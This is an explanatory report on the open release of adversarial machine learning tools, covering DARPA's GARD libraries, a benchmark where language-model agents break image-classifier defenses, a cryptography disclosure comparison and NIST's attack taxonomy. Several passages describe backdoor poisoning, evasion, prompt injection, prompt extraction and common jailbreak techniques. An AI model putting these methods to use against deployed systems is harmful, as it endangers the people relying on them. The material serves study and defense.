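IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* is the military extension of ART. It offers a smaller selection of ART's methods, adds guides for testers and supports the protocols that let JATIC's tools work together. Its documentation describes it as tailored to Defense Department use and sorts attacks by whether they can work physically, how they alter the input and how much access they need. HEART also has an interface for people who write little code, which would help an inexperienced attacker as much as a military tester who is new to AI.

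It is harder to establish whether developers still maintain these tools in 2026:

- **The original Armory** is no longer in development. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* shows no code changes in the year before its last check, and a notice there sends everyone outside GARD to armory-library.
- **Armory-library** remained public in late 2025. The same notice describes it as under active development, but no release or code change in 2026 has been confirmed.
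- **ART** had reached version 1.20.1 by September 2025. IBM describes it as under continuous development, without a date, and no later release has been confirmed.
- **HEART** had reached version 0.5.0 by September 2025, according to *heart-library*. Its documentation was still online in July 2026, which does not show that anyone was updating the code.
- **JATIC** still appeared among the resources in CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* in March 2026, and CDAO continued to list it in July.

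A tester needs maintained tools with current attacks to certify a new model, but an attacker may still be able to use old code against an old system.

### AI agents and Google's practice defenses

Google's exercises later became part of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a test for language-model agents. The agent received the code for a defense and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images so that the defended model misclassified them. The program could change each pixel only up to a fixed limit. The attack succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

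Of the benchmark's 75 defenses, 24 come from Google's course, which uses real defenses rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible. The other 51 come from researchers' own code. To find them, the team narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 suitable ones with public code. Most of that code would not run even after a few hours of work.

The team published its first results in March 2025 and stronger ones in July, in a conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). The table's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the March version.

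| AI system | Google's exercises broken | Real-world defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Researchers' untidy code caused much of the difficulty. The agents had to run the defended model, make it possible to compute a gradient, try a one-step attack, and then try a many-step attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses running, obtained gradients for 22, and completed the one-step attack on 13 and the many-step attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

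Carlini and colleagues found that giving a model an existing paper on how to break a particular defense did not significantly improve its results. Those models, at least, were not held back by a lack of published instructions. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense.

The benchmark uses Google's exercises for both defense and offense. It is meant partly to warn when AI systems become able to attack other AI systems, but it measures and rewards skill at attacking, and its code is public. The agents' logs are also public, and Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* sorts them by defense and by whether the attack succeeded.

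### Evidence of other uses

The clearest other uses are defensive. *Segment and Complete* (2021) labeled exactly which pixels in the APRICOT photographs belong to each patch, then used the photos to test a defense that finds a patch, removes it and passes the cleaned image to the detector. MITRE had hoped researchers would use the dataset in much this way.

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) later retrained that defense in the CARLA simulator to compare it with a new method. The older defense removed noisy patches perfectly but failed to detect a mosaic pattern called AdvCaT. MITRE's team had warned of much the same problem in 2019. The 2025 paper is connected to GARD indirectly, through a defense that other researchers had tested on APRICOT.

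Xu and colleagues used GARD's materials to develop an attack that uses printed images. Printers and cameras distort an image in ways that are hard to describe with a formula, so changes too small for people to notice often stop working in print. The team printed each altered image, photographed it and measured the loss on the photo. They then ignored the distortion when computing the gradient, which is the same method that defeats a rounding defense.

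In a small test with six images, the classifier correctly identified five of the unaltered printouts. It still identified three after ordinary many-step attacks, with changes limited to 4 out of 255 levels of pixel brightness, but none after the new method. The team also attacked an object detector from Armory in the CARLA simulator. Nearly invisible patches reduced its score on a standard measure of detection accuracy from 43.29% to 4.22%.

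Xu and colleagues call the attack novel, although its central technique was already known from attacks on digital defenses. GARD's rules tried to separate new attacks from adaptations of published ones, and this case shows how hard that is. The researchers said they wanted to persuade companies to take physical attacks seriously, but an adversary could use the same method against a surveillance camera.

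There is no confirmed case of a criminal, a foreign military or a research group in a rival country such as China using GARD's tools against an American system. There is also no confirmed case of Chinese researchers using them for ordinary academic work, but no thorough survey of Chinese papers and code is available. Such use would be unsurprising, given how long ART has been free to download.

Ecosyste.ms recorded 227 downloads of the original Armory package in one month, as well as 66 forks (copies of the code made by other developers). These figures do not show who downloaded the package or why. Armory's license lets anyone use the code without registering, and a military laboratory that used it to plan an attack would have no reason to say so.

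In a March 2025 presentation, more than three years after promoting GARD's tools to the public, DARPA (2025) told prospective SABER bidders that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The statement concerns military operations, not civilian systems, where criminals had already fooled commercial malware and phishing detectors.

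## Cryptography: the precedent DARPA cited

The record of who has used GARD's tools isn't enough to judge whether DARPA was right to promote them, so the case for doing so rests largely on Draper's comparison with cryptography. DARPA quoted him as saying that GARD was "taking a page from cryptography" by building a community that exchanges ideas and tools openly. Cryptographers publish most of their methods and try to break each other's. But the field's history includes a long-kept official secret as well as a famous open contest, and in December 2026 two AI companies were withholding new attacks on ciphers in consultation with the US government.

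### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published a set of rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In a modern cipher the key is a short random number, often 128 bits long.

An army may issue the same cipher machine to thousands of operators, and sooner or later the enemy will capture a machine or bribe an operator. The army can then issue new keys overnight if its security depends only on the key, but it must replace every machine if its security depends on a secret design.

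The principle requires designers only to assume that the enemy has the design, not to publish it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has kept many of its ciphers secret. Draper relied on a separate argument for publishing, which is that designers are bad at finding flaws in their own work and a public design attracts strangers who will look for them.

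### The Data Encryption Standard and a secret attack

In the early 1970s NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. It chose a design from IBM, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The bureau published the whole algorithm, consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, but IBM and the government left parts of the design unexplained, chiefly the S-boxes, eight tables that each replace six bits with four and give DES most of its strength. Some critics suspected that the NSA, which had advised IBM, had planted a weakness in them.

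The explanation turned out to be an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which IBM's team knew about by 1974. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages, P and P′, that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the difference changes inside the cipher. The difference is useful because the unknown key K drops out of it when the cipher mixes the key in:

(P ⊕ K) ⊕ (P′ ⊕ K) = P ⊕ P′

Here ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The S-boxes then change the difference unpredictably, but some results occur more often than others. The attacker links the more likely results into a chain through the cipher's rounds. If each of three rounds produces the expected difference with a probability of 1/4, about one pair in 64 will follow the whole chain. Those pairs reveal bits of the key used in the last round. IBM resisted the attack by choosing S-boxes that keep these probabilities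 low.

Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design, told this history in IBM's research journal in 1994. He wrote that after discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design reasons secret because they would have revealed differential cryptanalysis. The technique worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. This is a stated official reason for keeping a general method of attack secret, the opposite of the policy that Draper drew from the same field.

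The secret lasted about 16 years, until two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, worked out the attack independently and published it in 1990. By 1992 they had a version that was faster than an exhaustive search for a DES key, but it required 2⁴⁷ chosen messages encrypted under the victim's key, about a petabyte of data, so DES was safe from it in practice. The attack was practical against FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese telephone company NTT had published in 1987, 13 years after IBM learned of the attack. Breaking FEAL's eight-round version took only a few thousand chosen messages.

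So the secrecy protected DES users, because IBM had built the defense into the cipher, but it left anyone who designed a cipher without knowing what IBM knew exposed. American codebreakers may have wanted the secrecy for that reason.

A closed team can also miss weaknesses. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that the S-boxes resisted less well, and a year later he used it to recover a DES key. The flaw that finished DES was its 56-bit key, which outside critics had said was too short since the 1970s. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for about $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours by trying one after another.

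### The Advanced Encryption Standard

NIST chose the replacement differently, by inviting designers anywhere in the world in 1997 to submit ciphers for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Designers had to publish their ciphers in full and let anyone use them free of charge if they won. In 1998 NIST accepted 15 candidates and asked the public to attack them, which competitors had a strong motive to do. Cryptographers in the audience worked out an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it.

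NIST narrowed the candidates to five in 1999 and the next year chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. In 2003 the US government approved the versions of AES with longer keys even for top secret information. The best known general attack on the 128-bit version still needs about 2¹²⁶ operations, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key, which is impractical.

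This history best fits Draper's argument, but it involved ciphers that almost no one relied on yet. A successful attack on an AES candidate embarrassed the cipher's designers but harmed no users. Similarly, researchers could break GARD's new defenses before anyone put them into a car. But GARD's attack code also works on image classifiers and malware detectors that were already in use.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

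On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies judged that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. In its guidance, the NSA told them to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use.

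In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics and "have always existed", but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and exactly when they found the flaws, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

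Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain a matter for national security.

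No official has publicly identified the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026) collected the unconfirmed claims in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken, though cryptographers use that word for attacks that may be far from practical. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a major cryptographic library, suspected something similar based on which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged. If he is right, the warning gave away part of the secret, because an agency can hardly tell people which methods to stop using without also telling attackers where to look.

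The government is also considering controls on the research. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). The NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive work of this kind, and requiring that it get a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The legal basis is not obvious, because the executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, and these results came from private companies.

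Giving the government a first look at research has a precedent. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Clearances would go much further than voluntary review. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose access to it.

### Withholding an attack and stopping the research

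The 2026 decision resembles the one about DES. In both cases a company found a powerful attack and withheld it after consulting the NSA. But in the 1970s the public did not learn that the attack existed, and NTT got no warning. In 2026 officials withheld what an attacker would most want, but they announced the problem and told everyone what to switch to, which was what most defenders needed.

The outcome could still resemble DES if Anthropic and OpenAI's methods become classified and stay so, because the government would then have repeated the policy that Coppersmith described. The companies' statement gave no date for publishing the methods. If they publish once most systems have moved to the new standards, they will have delayed disclosure, as is usual in computer security. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the owner time to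 fix it and then publishes.

Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the weakness. Nothing public shows that it did. The NSA could use a weakness like this against foreign communications for as long as nobody else found it, so it may have an interest in secrecy that people who rely on the cipher don't share.

Critics have objected more to the research pause than to the withholding. The Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser supports responsible disclosure of attacks on deployed systems, particularly when people need time to prepare, but opposes slowing the research, arguing that adversaries can make the same discoveries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's reputation, but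 Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more deferential to the government. Geo News quotes him as saying that it was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research.

Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would do the work American ones could not. The DES history only partly supports him. Outsiders did find differential cryptanalysis, but it took them 16 years, a long time for an intelligence agency to hold an advantage. The interval is probably much shorter now. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, though they have not said whether these were the same ones. One of Reuters' sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right,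 a pause of that length could use up most of the lead.

### An attack that Anthropic did publish

Anthropic had published a different cryptographic attack on November 30, two days before the government's warning. It concerns structured lattices, the grids of points on which several of NIST's post-quantum standards depend. Anthropic had shared the results with several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and their group, CIRG, released *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day of publication.

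The attack would run on a quantum computer, and the computation it needs grows much more slowly than experts had expected as the cipher's parameters increase. At the parameter sizes in use, however, it needs vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, which are themselves far from feasible. CIRG therefore advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards at the highest security level they can support, and to design systems that let them quickly replace one scheme with another. NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its standards.

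One company thus published one attack and withheld another within a week. Both are mathematical results about ciphers that are or soon will be widely used, and both interest rival governments. But nobody can read anyone's messages with the lattice attack, while the withheld weaknesses affect cryptography that people depend on today. Publishing the lattice attack also gave researchers time, before the new standards are widely adopted, to find out whether anyone could improve it.

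### Where the comparison holds

Draper was right that both fields learn which defenses work by attacking them. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI similarly wrote that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Magenta's designers presumably thought their cipher was secure, just as the inventors of many machine learning defenses thought theirs worked until someone broke them with an adaptive attack.

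Kerckhoffs's assumption also applies to machine learning. Because models leak, a developer should assume that an attacker will learn the model's design and the defense around it. DARPA pointed out in 2019 that keeping these secret would not stop blind attacks, which don't require that knowledge.

### Where the comparison fails

A machine learning model has nothing that corresponds to a cryptographic key. Kerckhoffs's principle allows everything about a cryptographic system except the key to be public, because the key is a small secret that its owner can change in a moment. A developer can keep a model's parameters private, but black-box attacks work without access to them, and replacing them means training a new model.

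The difference in provable security between cryptography and machine learning is less clear than it first appears. Vassilev and colleagues note in NIST's taxonomy that widely used machine learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, which would show that an attacker must fail even with unlimited computing power. But AES has no such proof either, and neither do the elliptic curves that protect websites. The standard example of a cipher that does is the one-time pad, which needs a new random key as long as the message each time. Trust in most other ciphers depends on long public scrutiny and on the belief that certain mathematical problems are hard, and the findings of December 2026 show that such a belief can be wrong.

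The fields differ more sharply in how their systems have fared under attack. A quarter of a century of public effort has cut the work needed to break 128-bit AES by a factor of about four, which still leaves it infeasible. Attackers can often fool an undefended image classifier with a single gradient step, and defenses that looked sound have fallen within months to people who knew how they worked. Cryptographers call a cipher broken when an attack beats exhaustive search, even if the attack is impractical, and by that standard nearly every deployed model is broken.

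Cryptographers can also define failure exactly, for example as an attacker recovering the key with less than a stated amount of work. Researchers who defend an image classifier usually promise only that it will resist changes up to some size ε. Even a proof of this would not cover a sticker, a rotation or a new camera angle. Nobody has a full mathematical definition of which images a person would still recognize as a stop sign.

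Finally, people can replace a vulnerable cipher with a safer one, whereas a developer who replaces a vulnerable image classifier usually gets another vulnerable one. NIST had finished its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so replacements were available when the bad news came in 2026, and Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already used post-quantum encryption. Replacing a cipher doesn't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded, and Soghoian warns that a rushed changeover can be costly and take down important systems.

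This last difference both strengthens and weakens the case for openness. Because the NSA could name a replacement, it could protect people without explaining the attack. A carmaker told only that its sign classifier had a weakness could do almost nothing, since every sign classifier has one. Its engineers need the attack itself to measure how badly the system fails and to train or shield it as well as they can. In that respect, Draper's case for releasing attack code is stronger than the cryptographic precedent he cited. But a published attack on a cipher loses most of its value once users have switched, while one on machine learning may keep working for years because no complete fix exists.

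### Classes of attack and unpatched weaknesses

Cryptographers' practice in 2026 was to withhold the details of weaknesses that threatened a system in use, and to publish general methods that did not. Most of what GARD released was general, and its ban on military systems and data kept it from studying the weaknesses of particular weapons.

Publishing a general attack method can expose specific systems. Differential cryptanalysis was a class of attack, but for anyone using NTT's cipher FEAL, its publication amounted to the release of an unpatched weakness. General methods and specific vulnerabilities overlap far more in machine learning, where one technique can work on thousands of deployed models and their owners have no complete patch. Coordinated disclosure relies on a fix arriving before publication. An agency that applied this rule literally to evasion attacks would never publish any,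 and the people defending those models would have little to test against.

An agency can still apply the rule to specific products. If its researchers find a way to make a company's AI assistant leak users' mail, the company can often block that route even though it cannot fix prompt injection in general. The agency can then tell the company first, publish the class of attack, and withhold the working details until the company has blocked the route.

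## NIST's attack taxonomy: contents, reasons and revisions

NIST's taxonomy deals almost entirely with classes of attack. In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues classify general methods such as backdoor poisoning and prompt injection, briefly explain how each one works, and discuss defenses against it. They mention particular products only in cases that were already public, such as when researchers fooled a malware detector. The report is voluntary guidance for people who design, test, deploy or govern AI systems.

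### The five dimensions

To classify an attack, a reader answers five questions about it.

| Dimension | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| System type | What kind of AI is the target? | Predictive or generative |
| Life-cycle stage | When does the attack take place? | During training or after deployment |
| Goal | What does the attacker want? | To break availability, integrity or privacy, or to enable misuse |
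| Capabilities | What can the attacker control? | For example the training data, the model, or only the queries sent to it |
| Knowledge | What does the attacker know about the system? | Everything (white-box), little or nothing (black-box), or something in between (gray-box) |

Predictive systems sort or score things, as a spam filter does, while generative ones produce text, images or other content. The stage at which an attack occurs affects who can stop it. With generative models, one company may collect the data, another may train the model and a third may build an application on it, so the third can inherit a weakness it had no chance to prevent.

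Three of the goals come from ordinary computer security. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, for instance by sending inputs that take it far more time and energy to process. An attack on integrity makes the system give answers that suit the attacker. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information, which may be the training data or the design of the model itself. Misuse applies only to generative systems and means getting around a developer's limits on what the model will produce.

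For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test data or the source code; the ability to send queries; and "label limit". The last is a restriction, in which the attacker can add training examples but can't choose their labels, as when someone uploads malware to a shared scanning service and antivirus software labels it. For generative systems, the list includes "resource control", the power to change a web page or document that a model will later read. An attacker needs this power to inject instructions into someone else's AI assistant.

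Few real attackers have white-box access. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how a system holds up in the worst case.

The 2025 edition also has an index that assigns an identifier to each of 23 attack types. The index groups them under five headings: NISTAML.01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy, .04 for misuse and .05 for supply chain attacks, which are classified by their route into a system rather than by the attacker's goal.

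### Classifying a backdoor in a road-sign classifier

Suppose a company is training a classifier to recognize road signs and buys some of its pictures from a contractor. One of the contractor's employees adds pictures of stop signs that each have a small yellow square, and labels them as speed limit signs. The finished model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but it reads a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit. The attacker then puts a yellow square on a real stop sign. The classification goes as follows:

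1. **System type.** The model assigns labels to pictures, so it is predictive.
2. **Stage.** The attacker corrupts the data during training, although the harm comes later, when a car meets the altered sign.
3. **Goal.** The model still works for everyone else and leaks nothing, but it gives an answer that the attacker chose. This violates integrity (NISTAML.02).
4. **Capabilities.** The attacker needs control of training data to plant the association, and control of test data, in this case the physical sign, to trigger it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require both.
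5. **Knowledge.** The attacker does not need the model's parameters or its architecture. This makes the attack black-box, or gray-box if the employee knows something about how the company trains its models.

The result is backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). The identifier does not show what the attacker knows, so two attacks with the same identifier can differ a lot in difficulty.

Small changes to the story lead to a different entry in the index:

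| Change to the example | Classification |
|---|---|
| The employee can add pictures but not choose their labels | Clean-label backdoor (.021) |
| The attacker never touches the training data and designs a sticker that fools the finished model | Evasion (.022) |
| The attacker wants the model to misread a few chosen pictures, with no trigger | Targeted poisoning (.024) |
| The attacker edits the model's parameters directly | Model poisoning (.026) |
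| The attacker corrupts so much data that the classifier becomes useless | Data poisoning that breaks availability (.013) |

The distinction between backdoor poisoning (.023) and evasion (.022) matters because the defenses differ. The company could stop the employee by checking the pictures it buys, but those checks would not stop a sticker that fools a model trained on untampered pictures. The experiment with black and white stickers on road signs that Vassilev and colleagues describe was evasion, even though it looks much like the backdoor in this example.

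The index has some flaws. Prompt injection's identifier, .018, comes from the availability series, but the attack is also listed under integrity, privacy and misuse. Two identifiers used in the body of the report, .016 and .017, are missing from the index. In June 2025 NIST noted an error on the first page of the index in the edition by Vassilev and colleagues. These flaws matter little to someone reading about attacks, but they could cause problems for a company that uses the identifiers in its software.

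### How much detail an attacker gets

Vassilev and colleagues cover backdoor poisoning in about four pages. They describe the BadNets patch attack in three sentences, without saying how many pictures to alter, how large to make the patch or how to train the model. They then describe later variants, most of them in a sentence with a reference. These include triggers that move around the image, triggers that look like natural reflections, and backdoors that survive when another developer retrains the model's last layers on clean data. An attacker would have to find the cited paper and then obtain or write the code, so this part of the taxonomy saves less work than a research paper does.

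The descriptions of attacks on language models are closer to instructions. A jailbreak, which gets a model to produce output its developer has forbidden, is often just text, so a reader who knows the technique can try it at once. Vassilev and colleagues list several techniques, including asking the model to begin its answer by agreeing, telling it not to refuse, giving it a role to play, and encoding the request or translating it into a less common language. They also print a short query that asks a model to repeat its conversation. A small set of such fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the hidden prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. Describing these attacks is almost the same as releasing them, although the techniques were well known by 2025.

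The report also describes an attack that has a simple remedy. The publisher of a large image collection may distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker who buys some of those domains can replace the pictures with poisoned ones. In the presentation *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025), the taxonomy's lead author, said that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can be enough. The remedy is for the publisher to post a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Developers can then check each picture they download, so defenders can fix this particular weakness once they have read about it.

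The report contains no working attack code, but it directs readers to some. Vassilev and colleagues name two public libraries that carry out membership inference, an attack that determines whether a person's record was in the training data. They also name Garak and PyRIT, open-source tools for finding weaknesses in models, and half a dozen sets of test prompts for measuring how easily people can jailbreak a model. For AI agents, they point to AgentDojo, which tests whether data returned by a tool can hijack an agent. Other organizations had already released all of this material, so NIST only made it easier to find.

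### What the report reveals about defenses

An attacker may learn more from the sections on defenses than from those on attacks, because Vassilev and colleagues openly describe where each defense falls short.

| Attack | Defenses they discuss | Weaknesses they report |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Training on attacked inputs; averaging over noisy copies; formal proofs | Lower accuracy or high cost; proofs do not scale to large models |
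| Targeted poisoning | Access controls, data checks, records of where data came from | "Notoriously challenging" to prevent; researchers have proved that some versions can't be stopped in general |
| Backdoor poisoning | Removing suspicious data, reconstructing the trigger, inspecting the model | Most assume a fixed trigger in an image classifier; some fail on malware detectors |
| Prompt injection | Extra training, detectors, marking untrusted text | None gives full protection |

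The limits on backdoor defenses are partly mathematical. One group of researchers showed that defenders cannot distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. Another group, led by Shafi Goldwasser, introduced backdoors designed to be undetectable, which would be a serious problem for anyone who buys a model if attackers can make them practical. Defenders can train one model to recognize backdoors in others, and this can work on several kinds of data, but they first have to train thousands of example models.

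Since defenders can rarely fix these problems completely, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that an attack will succeed. For example, a developer can limit an AI assistant's access to sensitive data, or let it interact with untrusted websites only through a narrow interface. Organizations that believed a vendor's claim to have solved prompt injection would have little reason to take these precautions.

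Differential privacy is the defense with the strongest theory, and it shows why even a good guarantee may need an attack to test it. It limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the output of a calculation. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be the calculation. For any set of outputs S, differential privacy requires that

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

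The parameter ε measures how much privacy the calculation can lose. At ε = 0.1, including someone's record can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely. Organizations often choose much larger values because strong privacy makes the results less accurate. The 2020 US census used ε = 19.61, which would allow a factor of more than 300 million in the formula above, so it is hard to tell from the guarantee alone how well the data are protected. The actual protection may be far better, because the formula covers the worst case.

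Analysts measure a system's privacy by attacking it themselves. They insert artificial records, called canaries, into the training data and test whether an attacker could detect them. Training lowers a model's loss on the examples it has seen, so in a simple test, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. If the guesses are much better than chance, privacy is weaker than the developer hoped. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this kind of audit alongside theoretical analysis.

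The census is also a precedent for a federal agency attacking its own system. The Census Bureau ran a large-scale study of whether someone could reconstruct individual records from published census data, and the results led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

### The reasons NIST gives

The main reason Vassilev and colleagues give for the taxonomy is to establish "a common language for the rapidly developing AML landscape" (AML is adversarial machine learning). Machine learning researchers and computer security specialists often use different terms for the same thing. The taxonomy is meant to inform later standards and practice guides, which will need agreed definitions before they can give advice on attacks such as clean-label poisoning.

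Vassilev and colleagues give a second reason, which is to make organizations aware of the limits of widely used defenses so they can manage their risks better. They do not recommend how much risk an organization should accept, because they think that depends too much on how the organization uses the system.

NIST also calls for better defenses. It describes making models robust against suppliers who tamper with them as "a critical open problem", and complains that papers on defenses are hard to compare because researchers use different assumptions and methods. It wants standard benchmarks, and it wants the inventors of a defense to try to break it themselves. Draper made a very similar case for GARD's tools, but NIST is asking other people to do the testing and is not supplying a testbed.

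Vassilev gave more practical reasons for the index, saying it lets people refer precisely to an attack, helps companies build products that check compliance, and helps universities design courses. According to NIST's page on the report, the report's aims similarly include providing shared terminology and a taxonomy, and describing the limits of existing defenses.

None of these stated purposes addresses the possibility that attackers might use the report. They explain why NIST wants the taxonomy to be useful, and that is almost enough to explain why it published the report, since a voluntary vocabulary works only if people can read it. A restricted version could have reached government contractors, but not most of the companies, teachers and standards writers that NIST had in mind. This explanation is an inference from the report's purpose, though a fairly safe one.

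In one passage, Vassilev and colleagues do recommend some secrecy. They list measures that may make direct attacks on language models harder, including limiting the release of public information and artifacts, restricting the number of queries a user can send, and returning less detail with each answer. They add that such limits can also interfere with legitimate uses. This advice concerns what a company discloses about its own model. It is compatible with publishing general methods, because an attacker who knows how model extraction works still has to find out about the particular model.

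### Evidence that the material was already public

Vassilev and colleagues base the report on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. They cite at least 449 references, a small sample of the more than 11,000 they counted in the field. The earliest example of evasion they cite dates from 1988. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to use gradients to fool neural networks and simpler models.

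Attackers had also attacked machine learning systems without help from a taxonomy. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, which verifies identities for state unemployment agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures. Prosecutors said that a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the company's face recognition, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's filter. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay less than a day after releasing it in 2016 because users had taught it to misbehave.

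These cases support the view that the taxonomy revealed few secrets, but they are weaker evidence that it gives attackers no help. Someone new to the field could spend weeks working out which defenses fail against which attacks. Vassilev and colleagues have done much of that work, which would save time for both attackers and companies choosing a defense.

### NIST's warning about poisoning tools

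In a discussion of how large training datasets have become, Vassilev and colleagues warn that new, freely available tools for poisoning data make it more likely that someone will corrupt collections of training images on a large scale. Developers made these tools so that artists could protect their copyright, but the tools "may become harmful in the hands of people with malicious intent".

Nightshade, from the University of Chicago, is a well-known tool of this kind. It changes a picture in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on it. The model may, for example, learn to associate the word "dog" with pictures of cats. Artists use Nightshade to discourage companies from training on images without permission, but someone else could use it to damage a model whose developers had the right to use their data.

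The warning shows that people at NIST accept the basic worry about publishing attack tools. It would apply equally to the poisoning attacks in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Yet Vassilev and colleagues do not conclude that the developers should have withheld the poisoning tools, and they give a reference that helps readers find them. They then describe ways to reduce the damage, such as cleaning the data, using cryptography to confirm its origin, and training models in ways that limit the effect of a few bad examples. They are unsure how well these will work as attacks become more sophisticated.

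They also do not explain why poisoning tools deserve a warning when the testing tools they recommend elsewhere do not. One guess is that intended use matters, since Garak and PyRIT help developers examine their own models, whereas an artist who poisons a picture means to harm someone else's model. Another guess is that scale also matters, since thousands of people could put poisoned images online without coordinating.

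### From the 2019 draft to the 2026 draft

The first version, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), appeared in October 2019, the year DARPA called for proposals for GARD. It proposed a set of terms for public comment. One of its five authors worked at NIST and the other four at MITRE, which later created ATLAS. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) announced the draft with a comment deadline of December 16, which NIST later extended to January 30, 2020.

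NIST never finished that version. In December 2020 the NCCoE was still reviewing the comments, and on March 8, 2023 NIST replaced the draft with a new one. Mitchell (2023) reported in *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing ‘adversarial machine learning’* that the public had until September 30 to comment, and that NIST wanted the long period to encourage extensive public involvement. NIST published the finished edition in January 2024.

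The March 2025 edition kept the same basic plan. According to NIST, the authors updated and reorganized the section on generative AI to reflect new technology and how businesses were using it, and added the index. The January 2024 edition had a separate discussion of the choice between open and closed models. The 2025 edition has no separate heading for the subject but covers it in several places. Vassilev and colleagues point out, for example, that a text string that jailbreaks a model with downloadable weights may also work on a commercial model that users can only query.

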